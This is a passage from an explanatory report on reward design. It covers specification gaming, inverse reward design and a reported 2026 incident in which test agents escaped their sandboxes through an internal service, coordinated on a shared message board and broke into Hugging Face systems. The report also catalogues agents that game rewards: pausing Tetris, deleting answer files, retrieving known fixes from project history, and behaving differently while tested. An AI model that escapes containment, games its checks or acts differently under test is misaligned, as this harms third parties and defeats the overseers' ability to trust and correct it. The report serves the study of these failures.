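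If she gives 0.4 points for writing "unreadable", that entry scores higher on average than a made-up figure, whatever the state of the camera. An honest attempt scores higher than both if the robot reads the dial correctly more than 40% of the time. Deducting half a point for every wrong entry has a similar effect. A made-up figure then averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 points, less than the 0 for an admission, and an honest attempt averages more than 0 if its chance of success is above one in three.

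If the reward for writing "unreadable" is below 0.3, the robot with the fogged lens still does best by making up figures. If it is 0.95, even a robot with a good camera should write "unreadable" every day, unless it can tell which of its readings are right. The reward has to lie between the chance that a fake passes and the chance that honest work succeeds, and the designer got the second number wrong. She has some room for error, because any reward between 0.3 and 0.9 works for the camera she imagined, and any reward above 0.3 stops the robot with the fogged lens from inventing figures.

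Agents can also game a reward for honesty. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had, among other things, learned to exploit an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The rainfall robot could do the same by writing "12 mm, possibly unreadable" every day, if the program rewarded both the reading and the disclaimer.

A designer could limit this by rewarding the agent for admitting it can't do a task only when she has made the task impossible herself, as in ImpossibleBench. An agent that declined everything would lose the reward for all the other tasks. But an agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks and keep faking success on those that are impossible by accident. Neither of the studies of declining trained a model this way, so how well it would work is unknown.

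### A correct reward that the agent cannot use

Faking produces a high score, which can hide the designer's mistake. An agent may also score badly on a reward that matches exactly what she wants, because it plans or learns too poorly to benefit from it. The garden robot that looked only three steps ahead had this problem.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the matter through evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but animals find many other things rewarding, such as food and play. The paper asks which rewards would lead a given learner to the greatest fitness. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, put the question in terms of a designer. A reward function usually does two jobs, since it measures how well the agent has done and also guides what the agent does. Sorg separates them and looks for the guiding reward

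R* = the R that maximises E[U(h)],

where h is the history of everything that happens when the agent acts on reward R, U(h) is the designer's own score for that history, and E is the average over possible histories. Inverse reward design starts from the same problem and works backwards, from the reward to the designer's objective.

If the designer's objective is among the candidates, R* can never do worse than it, and it can do better only if the agent is limited.

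Sorg and colleagues measured the possible gain in a second experiment with the simulated bird and its three corridors. This time there was no limit on how far ahead the bird could plan, but it could see a worm only when standing on it, and it did not remember which corridors it had checked. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

The designer's objective was again the number of worms eaten. The alternative reward combined 0.147 points for eating with a bonus of up to 0.989 for an action the bird had not tried lately in the same situation. The bonus was proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the action there. Repeating an action from the previous step earned no bonus, and repeating one from ten steps ago earned 90% of the maximum. Both weights came from a computer search.

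| Bird | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating only | 2 |
| Moving at random | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and for neglected actions | 14,900 |
| Able to remember where it has looked | 23,100 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the bird got stuck because its model of the world predicted food where it had found food before. Adding a bonus to the reward kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor. A designer who wrongly believed that the bird could remember where it had searched would have had no reason to add the bonus.

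A designer who knows that the agent is limited still has to work out which reward to write. In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues introduced the hungry-and-thirsty grid and tried 3,240 rewards there on a trial-and-error learner. Every reward that did better than the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When Booth and colleagues later gave the same grid to their participants, the participants had no such search to help them.

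### When the limits lift

A reward that makes up for a weakness can do harm once the weakness is gone. Sorg shows how sharply the best reward can change, using a simulated world with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 points and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to eat a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it and use it as bait. The agent needs about 12,000 steps of trial and error to master this.

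A computer search found the best reward for lifetimes of different lengths. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly encouraged eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm. The agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it, so the penalty kept it from trying. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward instead strongly encouraged eating fish and heavily penalised eating worms.

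If someone kept the first reward and let the agent run for 50,000 steps, it would go on eating worms and earn at most about 2,000 points. An agent with the second reward earns almost nothing for the first 12,000 steps but catches up at about 26,000, which implies a total of around 2,800 by the end. The designer's wishes and the grid are the same in both cases. Her belief that the agent has no time to benefit from fishing was true when she chose the reward, but extra training time made it false.

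A *potential-based shaping reward* avoids this danger. It assigns each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move. If Φ measures progress along the garden path, the robot gains when it moves forward and loses about as much when it moves back, so it gains nothing by circling a marker. Such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal. As Singh and colleagues explain, it has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each state is, and learning eventually overwrites those estimates. The bonus is therefore safe to leave in place when the agent improves. For the same reason, it can't help with a lasting limit, such as the bird's lack of memory, because the agent then needs guidance for life.

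A reward fitted to one learner can still work for another. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* reports that rewards learned over many lifetimes can carry over to different learning agents and to changes in how the environment works. But the fish example is reason enough to retest a tuned reward whenever the agent gets more time, memory or planning ability.

### Adjusting the reward as the agent improves

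The designer can also have an algorithm adjust the reward while the agent is running. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes one that makes small changes to the agent's reward in whichever direction improves the designer's own score. This relies less on guesses about the agent's limits, because the effects of those limits appear in the score. But the score must measure what the designer wants. The number of worms eaten does, but a match with the weather station does not, so an algorithm that tuned the robot's reward to get more matches could end up encouraging better guesses.

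*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) works through an example in which the reward changes with the learner's current policy. The learner starts by choosing among its actions at random. The first reward penalises only the worst action and treats all the others equally, so the learner drops that action and chooses at random among the rest. The next reward also penalises the second-worst action, and so on. With five actions, four such rounds would leave only the best one. Each reward is simple enough for a learner that considers only immediate reward, but the designer has to know which of the remaining actions is worst.

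## Recorded cases of specification gaming, sorted by the designer's mistake

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a flaw or went looking for one. Designers also find specification gaming by accident in their own projects, and the only record is usually a short account that someone gave afterwards. Researchers have gathered several dozen of these accounts in two collections.

### Where the cases come from

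Krakovna and colleagues keep a public list of specification gaming cases, which Krakovna published in April 2018 with 30 examples. By 2020 it had about 60, drawn from earlier lists and contributions by other researchers. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62. Anyone can propose a case through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition or is merely surprising. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, mentions a number of new submissions after a burst of publicity.

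The other collection comes from research on evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm makes many randomly changed copies of a program or design, scores each copy with a *fitness function*, which serves as the reward, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Only some of the 32 involve gaming; others describe valid but unexpected solutions, or results that resemble living things.

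In the 2024 copy of the list, 14 of the 62 entries cite Lehman and colleagues as a source, so adding the two collections' totals would count those cases twice.

### Twelve cases

The table below sorts twelve cases by the earlier test and the four kinds of belief error. "Too low" means the designer underestimated what the agent could do. Neither collection records designers' beliefs in these terms, so the assumptions in the third column and the labels in the last are interpretations, and the researchers involved might disagree with them.

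| Case | What scored well | What the designer seems to have assumed | What happened | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Hitting targets along the course | A boat that collects targets will also finish the race | The boat went in circles, hitting the same targets | Planning skill, too low |
| Flipped block | A high bottom face on a red block, in a task to stack it on a blue one | The face can rise only if the arm lifts the block | The arm turned the block upside down | Effects, too low |
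| Aircraft landing | Stopping a plane with little stress on plane, cable and pilot | The simulator calculates every force correctly | The controller produced forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero | Surroundings, too low |
| Line-following robot | Staying on the track | A robot that can only turn or go forward cannot reverse | It reversed along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns | Effects, too low |
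| Tetris | Playing without losing | The program will keep playing | It paused the game forever | Actions, too low |
| Hide-and-seek | Finding the players who hide | An agent standing on a box cannot move it | Agents gripped the box beneath them and "surfed" on it to the hiders | Effects, too low |
| Evolved radio | A circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal | The signal has to come from the circuit itself | The circuit picked up signals from nearby computers | Surroundings, too low |
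| Software repair | Passing hidden tests for a bug fix | Rolling a project back to an old version removes the later fix | Agents found the fix in the project's history | Surroundings, too low |
| Sorting program | Output in sorted order | The repaired program will output the numbers it receives | It always returned an empty list | Actions, too low |
| Food and poison | Eating food and avoiding poison | A network has to learn which objects are safe | It ignored the objects and ate every second one, because food and poison always alternated | Surroundings, too low |
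| Playing dead | Surviving a test that deleted organisms for copying themselves faster than their parents | Organisms behave the same way in the test as outside it | They stopped copying themselves during the test | Actions, too low |
| Robot arm | Reaching a point in mid-air | The arm's main motor works | The motor was off, so the arm whipped its elbow round to turn the whole robot | Actions, too high |

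Lehman and colleagues describe the aircraft, the sorting program, the poison, the organisms and the robot arm. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat and the block, and Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains the software repairs. The other four cases come from *Specification Gaming Examples*, which covers each in a sentence or two and includes little about what the designers were thinking.

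Researchers tested GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software, on a sorting program, but they checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg passed by discarding the numbers. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write tests with human programmers in mind. A person fixing a sorting program doesn't throw the numbers away, so nobody thinks to check that they are still there. In another GenProg experiment, one candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate got a perfect score. When the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

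The robot arm is the only case in the table in which the designers overestimated what the agent could do. They had disabled the motor without noticing when they modified their simulator. Evolution then took five times as long, so they looked at what the arm was doing. Had they known, they would have repaired the simulator but not changed the reward. The reward required only that the arm reach the target, which it did without the motor.

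A designer's false belief can also be harmless. Lehman and colleagues describe a team that evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot could not walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows. The score did not depend on the team's belief, so the result was a useful surprise.

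Some entries on Krakovna's list have other causes. The text generator's flipped sign was a coding mistake, and in the case of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, the people rating it, rather than the designers, held the false belief.

### Cases that fit more than one label

The table lists the boat race as a mistake about planning, because the designer seems to have expected an agent that maximised target points to race. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as a badly designed shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. But circling keeps scoring points only if targets reappear after the boat hits them. A designer who thought each target could score only once could have understood how an agent would plan and still been mistaken about the environment. She could have corrected that mistake by watching the targets for a minute, without learning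 anything about reinforcement learning.

The flipped block may be partly a value error. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller specification would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer who learned that the arm could flip blocks would add the first condition. She might still leave out the second, and then the arm could score by holding the red block in the air away from the blue one. That omission would be another belief error if she expected the arm to put the block down in the right place, but a value error if she just failed to write down that stacking involves the block underneath.

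A simulator bug could count as a coding mistake if the designer wrote the simulator. In the aircraft case, the overflow corrupted the number that the score used. In NERO, a video game with evolving robots, the robots learned to wiggle up walls that players had placed for them to walk around. Few people knew of this bug in the game engine, so the developers had a false belief about software they relied on. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bug matters less than a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer's picture of the world is simpler than the world the agent acts in. On that view, both cases are mistakes about the surroundings, regardless of who wrote the code.

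It is also possible that the designer made no mistake. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from undesirable, such as the flipped block, to desirable, such as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Box surfing could count as either. A researcher who wants to see what agents can discover may be delighted with it, but one who wants behaviour that would work with real boxes will have to fix the physics.

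### Repairs that rested on new assumptions

When designers find a loophole, they usually close it and run the agent again. Peter Krcah, one of Lehman's contributors, bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high, but when Krcah watched them, it turned out that each was a long pole with a heavy head, and that it kicked its foot into the air as it toppled over. The new score no longer rewarded motionless towers, but it relied on the false assumption that the lowest block could rise only if the creature jumped.

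The organisms that played dead got past two versions of the same test. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with a high mutation rate, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because Ofria had used the same inputs in every test and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

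Ofria made the test inputs match those in the main environment. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform these only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors, so he no longer had to assume anything about how behaviour in a test relates to behaviour elsewhere.

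William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model. The next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration without a third attempt.

### Answers left in a project's history

The software-repair case concerns a common way of training and testing coding agents. Designers copy a real project and roll the copy back to the version before programmers fixed a bug. They give the agent a description of the bug and judge its repair with hidden tests. Gui explains that rolling back changes which version is displayed but doesn't delete the later versions. Unless someone removes them, the correct fix is still in the copy. In 2025, people reported that agents were reading such fixes on SWE-bench, the set of repair tasks that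 Zhong and colleagues later altered.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a test by the coding-tool company Cursor, in which an AI reviewer checked 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Gui adds that the score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web. Because an AI reviewer can misjudge where an answer came from, that drop is useful support for its finding.

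Gui removed the answers and tested whether agents still looked for them. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel. The models had no internet access, and their copies of the projects contained no later versions. Nearly every model still searched for the fix on some tasks. Only two tasks prompted no searches, and harder tasks tended to prompt searches from more models.

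Gui concludes that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak the answer. If so, a designer's false belief about one environment can affect how an agent behaves in another where the belief is true. But Gui didn't train any models, so this explanation is a conjecture. The count also includes fairly innocent behaviour, such as listing the software installed on the machine. Gui accepts that such behaviour was ordinary engineering on one task, which was about a project that would not build.

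That was the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8 did anything that Gui's categories cover, and Gui takes this as a sign that recent Claude models no longer cheat this way. Cursor's audit of the same model suggests otherwise. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Gui counts routine browsing of a project's full history as honest even if it turns up the fix, while Cursor's reviewer could count it as retrieval.

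### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. An agent succeeds by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to see the most its models could do. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

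OpenAI had assumed that each agent could not leave its *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that could fetch it. In its technical report, the company says it balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". The agents used the service to get out. OpenAI had underestimated what they could do and overestimated how well the service would contain them. This report classifies both mistakes as "too low".

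It had also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately. Instead they used the service as a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July.

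Some of the tasks may have been impossible, as the test's creators had warned. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which made each of them about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up there. The agents also rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. Their situation resembles that of the robot with the fogged lens, except that these agents had far more powerful alternatives to honest work than making up a number.

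The agents also had a false belief about how they were being graded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them read the public version of the test and found that it checks both for the flag and for whether the agent used the intended weakness to get it. Most already had the right flag by cheating, but they kept trying to satisfy the second check, in some cases for days, although OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it. Greenblatt likewise describes agents that found a cheat for the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. A designer who knew exactly what these agents could do would still have mispredicted their behavior if she had reasoned from the actual grader, because the agents were trying to satisfy the one they believed was in use.

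OpenAI had several warnings. During training in May, agents began leaving each other messages through the service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw instances of both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it. Responders then found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through another route.

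The leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know that the message board existed or how much it mattered. The case is hard to classify because the designer is a company. The people who let the tests resume may have acted sensibly on what they believed, but colleagues had seen evidence weeks earlier that the belief was false. A company can fail to correct a false belief because the evidence against it reaches people other than those making the decision. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

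OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, through an interface with no setting for the time, and received the reward after taking control of the machine. The designers of the second task wrongly assumed that the agent had an ordinary way to do it, and did not foresee the way it found. Such attempts to probe the environment became more frequent during part of the training.

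OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that it has to combat constantly. It says it has closed the vast majority of the loopholes it has observed, but training runs are now so large that it cannot easily ensure every task has an honest solution. Reward hacking is also hard to distinguish from legitimate solutions, because designers often want an agent to find a clever shortcut. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It now monitors the written reasoning of agents in training and testing, and estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

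OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that took a rare combination of events. The break-in was by far the largest event in its account, but according to its timeline, the message board and the unauthorised internet access appeared in May, during ordinary training runs. The impossible tasks and the long working times were also built into the test. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that its customers' models run with. This also suggests that the attacks depended on the models' inclination rather than their ability.

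### Surprises are a biased sample

One recorded case shows that a behavior is possible, so a designer who is about to leave out a rule because they believe no agent could break it can check the collections for an agent that already has. Using the collections to judge how common each kind of mistake is would be much riskier.

People report cases that surprise them, and Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the observer expected. A collection of reported cases is therefore almost bound to be a collection of false beliefs. Value errors are less likely to surprise the designer. A traffic designer who gives too little weight to emissions, for example, gets roughly the traffic she predicted. Suppose designers write 1,000 flawed rewards, 200 with belief errors and 800 with value errors. If half of the belief errors and one in fifty of the value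 errors surprise their designers, there will be 100 belief errors and 16 value errors to report. Belief errors would then make up 86% of the reported cases but 20% of the flaws.

Eleven of the twelve cases in the table involve an agent that could do more than the designer supposed. When an agent can do less, it usually fails, and the designer fixes the problem without reporting it. The robot arm got into Lehman's collection only because it succeeded despite its broken motor.

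Accounts of what the designers believed are also reconstructions. Lehman and colleagues warn that an outcome looks more predictable once people know about it, and they argue that experimenters are in a good position to report their own surprise. But surprise shows only that the designer expected something else. She may have thought the outcome impossible, thought it unlikely, or never considered it, and she may not remember which when she later describes the case. Krakovna's list has columns for each case's description, authors and source, but none for what the designer expected. The specification is sometimes better evidence than anyone's memory. For example, Ofria's separate test environment makes sense only if organisms behave there as they do elsewhere.

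Nobody knows how many projects the cases came from. Lehman and colleagues give the number of submissions but not how many experiments their contributors ran without incident. Krakovna's list doubled in its first two years but barely grew in the next four, and the newest case in the 2024 copy dates from 2021. Agents kept gaming their specifications after 2021, but the list grows only when people send in cases, and they have less reason to once the behaviour is no longer novel. Cursor's audit avoids this problem because it started from a fixed set of 731 attempts, although its figure applies to one model on one set of tasks.

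## Inverse reward design

Most of the designers in those cases found out that a reward was wrong by watching an agent exploit it. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) gives the agent a reason to hesitate first. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, who proposed the method in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. How much that evidence reveals depends on the setting she wrote the reward for. (The abbreviation has a second meaning. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, IRD stands for iterative reward design, the automated cycle of writing, testing and revising rewards.)

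### A reward as evidence

In the original example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot comes to lava. Her reward function still returns a number for lava, but the number is arbitrary because none of her tests depended on it.

A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava. If the robot knows there was no lava where she tested it, it should instead treat the value of lava as unknown. Rewards that penalise, ignore or favour lava would all have produced the same driving in her tests, so the one she wrote is no evidence of which she meant.

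Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand each other. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. That conclusion depends on what the speaker knows. If she has seen only the top layer of the crate, the rest may well be red too. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which the designer knows the user's goal and the user has to infer what the designer knows about how an object works.

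The formal version begins with the designer's side of the problem. She has an intended reward, a model of the place where she expects the agent to work, a set of proxies she could write, and a model of what the agent would do with each one. The robot knows all of this except the intended reward, and it knows which proxy she wrote. The probability that she would write a given proxy is

P(proxy | intended reward) ∝ e^(β × V).

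V is the value, by the intended reward, of the behaviour she expects the proxy to produce. If she thinks several behaviours are possible, V is their average value. As before, β measures how reliably she chooses the proxy with the higher V. If V is one point higher for one of two proxies, she picks that proxy 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

### The posterior and its awkward constant

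Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, turns this round. The robot starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each candidate for the intended reward before it sees the proxy. It ends with a *posterior*, the probability of each candidate afterwards:

P(intended reward | proxy) ∝ prior × e^(β × V) / Z.

Z is the *normalising constant*, the total of e^(β × V) over every proxy she could have written. It matters because it differs between candidates. Suppose every route is worth 100 points more under one candidate than under another. The extra points multiply e^(β × V) by the same large factor for every proxy, including the one she wrote, so Z grows by that factor too and the candidate becomes no more probable.

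Z is very hard to calculate. The rewards in the paper are weighted sums of *features*, such as the number of steps on grass. With six features and ten possible weights for each, there are a million proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each proxy to find out what an agent would do. If the weights can take any value, the number of proxies is infinite.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first computes Z from a random sample of proxies plus the candidate itself, which they found helped. The second replaces the total over proxies with a total over routes, which amounts to *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out what it would have done with the proxy in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, so at β = 5 her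 reward counts as much as five demonstrations.

### Acting on the doubt

Having a posterior over reward functions doesn't change the robot's behavior if the robot plans with the average reward. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to three candidate reward functions, under which a step on lava is worth −10, 0 and +10. The average is 0, so the robot drives through lava just as it would if it were certain that lava didn't matter.

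Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot *risk-averse*. It samples candidate reward functions from the posterior and picks the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. In the example, lava now counts as −10, so the robot goes around it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example for a reward learned from demonstrations.

That 2026 paper describes a grid with a tile of unknown value on the short route to the goal. When the robot plans with the average, going through the tile is worth 8.0 and going around it is worth 5.2. When the robot subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, going through is worth 2.7, so it goes around.

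To find the worst case, the robot can either pick the one candidate reward function that is worst for the whole route or pick the worst candidate separately for each step. The stepwise version is more cautious, and it was much more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because it needs only a small sample of candidates. Each dangerous type of terrain must get a low reward from at least one candidate, but no single candidate has to give a low reward to all of them.

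The robot also needs a zero point for comparing candidate reward functions. Suppose one candidate scores the path 1 point above the lawn and another scores the lawn 2 points above the path. If the lawn counts as zero, the path's worst case is −2, so the robot takes the lawn. If the path counts as zero, the lawn's worst case is −1, so the robot takes the path, even though the designer's wishes haven't changed. Using the robot's average behaviour in training as the zero point worked best, probably because the training and test maps were so alike.

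An agent can be cautious without a posterior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. This avoids modeling how the designer chose her proxy, but someone has to decide how strong the correlation is.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the target. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. There were four conditions:

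| Condition | What the robot senses | What goes wrong on the test map |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava never mattered in training |
| Conflicting sensors | Two sensors that agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each square, with no lava indicator | A formula fitted to familiar terrain gives lava an arbitrary reward |
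| Classifier | A label of dirt, grass or target for each square | Lava gets one of the familiar labels |

In the last two conditions the terrain is *latent*, meaning the robot never observes it directly. The designer intends rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. For the raw observations, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains.

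"Inverse Reward Design" measured the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava square. With direct indicators, the IRD robot avoided the lava that a literal robot drove into, and the conflicting sensors misled it less often. It did about as well with raw observations, even though it had no feature that identified lava. Some of the candidate reward functions that fitted the training map happened to give the unfamiliar numbers a very low reward, so the cautious planner avoided squares with those numbers.

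The classifier made the task much harder for both robots. A classifier that has to choose among three labels will sometimes label lava as the target, and the reward function, which receives only the label, then has no evidence that the square was strange. Designers risk the same problem when they base an agent's reward on another program's output, as they often do.

A weakness of the measure is that a robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected the robot would have to use its posterior to ask the designer questions. They also note that the inference requires repeated planning, which is slow in complicated environments, and that it works only if the prior includes something close to the intended reward. If the robot described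 terrain by its colour values, for instance, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what Alice wants.

"Inverse Reward Design" models the designer's mistakes as random and independent of each other. This is its most important limitation for false beliefs, because a designer with a false belief leaves out the same penalty every time. The experiments also involved no people, and in the conditions with direct indicators, the researchers picked the proxies at random.

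### The flowerbed calculation

Lavaland shows that IRD can work when the designer did not foresee the robot's surroundings, provided the robot knows which surroundings she did foresee. The experimenters supplied that knowledge as the training map. The garden designer, by contrast, knows the flowerbed is there but believes the robot can't climb into it.

Suppose she could have written either of two proxies. Proxy A rewards only a quick arrival at the shed, and proxy B also penalizes entering the flowerbed. On a new scale, the straight route is worth 10 to her if she doesn't mind about the flowers and 5 if she does. The path is worth 9 either way. The robot initially assigns each attitude a probability of 1/2, and β is 1. She writes proxy A.

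If the robot assumes that the designer knew it could climb, it expects A to lead to the straight route and B to the path. A designer who didn't mind would value A at 10 and B at 9, and would write A with probability e^10 / (e^10 + e^9), or 73%. One who did mind would value A at 5 and B at 9, and would write A 1.8% of the time. The probability that she minds is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.731), or about 0.02.

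If the robot uses the designer's own model, it infers that she expected it to take the path under either proxy. Both proxies would then have looked equally good to her however she felt about flowers, so her choice between them is no evidence of how she felt.

| What the robot assumes | Chance of A if she doesn't mind | Chance of A if she minds | Probability that she minds, given A |
|---|---|---|---|
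| She knew it could climb | 73% | 1.8% | 0.02 |
| She thought it could not climb | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

If the probability is 0.02, the straight route has an average value of 9.9, which is higher than the path's. If the probability is 0.5, the average drops to 7.5, so the robot takes the path even without special caution. A worst-case planner also takes the path, because the straight route might be worth only 5.

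Worst-case planning also does not reliably protect a robot that starts from the wrong assumption. If the robot draws ten candidate reward functions from its posterior, there is a 78% chance that none of them includes a penalty for the flowers, and it will then treat the straight route as safe. Assuming a more competent designer makes the problem worse. At β = 2, the probability that she minds about the flowers falls to 0.0004, because the robot is more certain that she would have added a penalty if she wanted one.

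Under the demonstration shortcut, this robot treats the designer as having shown it how to drive over her flowers, though she never pictured it doing that.

The robot doesn't have to be sure what she believed. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to her having known it could climb, and treats whether she knew as independent of how she feels about flowers. The probability that she minds is then about 0.30, and the path still has the higher average value. The robot would have to be about 70% sure that she knew before the straight route had the higher average value.

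The definition of IRD allows for all this. Its models of the world and the agent describe what the designer expects, and neither has to be correct, so they can represent a designer who misjudges what an action does or how well the robot plans. Suppose she rewards the robot for passing path markers because she expects it to pass each one once. A robot given that expectation can infer that she wants it to follow the path, and needn't conclude that she wants it to circle. But IRD doesn't infer the designer's beliefs, so someone has to supply them. A programmer who makes the obvious choice and uses the real robot as the agent model will get the 0.02.

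Even with the right inputs, the robot learns only that it doesn't know what she wants. That uncertainty would also keep it off a bed of bare soil, although she might be glad for it to take the short cut.

### When the robot is wrong about the alternatives

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) analyses a closely related mistake. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy packaging caught her eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

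A *choice set* is the set of options a person could have chosen. Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids with lava, and robots that were wrong about which routes the people could have shown. They sorted the errors by how the person's actual choice set overlapped with the one the robot assumed, and by whether the best route was available to the person. They measured *regret*, here the reward lost because the robot assumed the wrong choice set.

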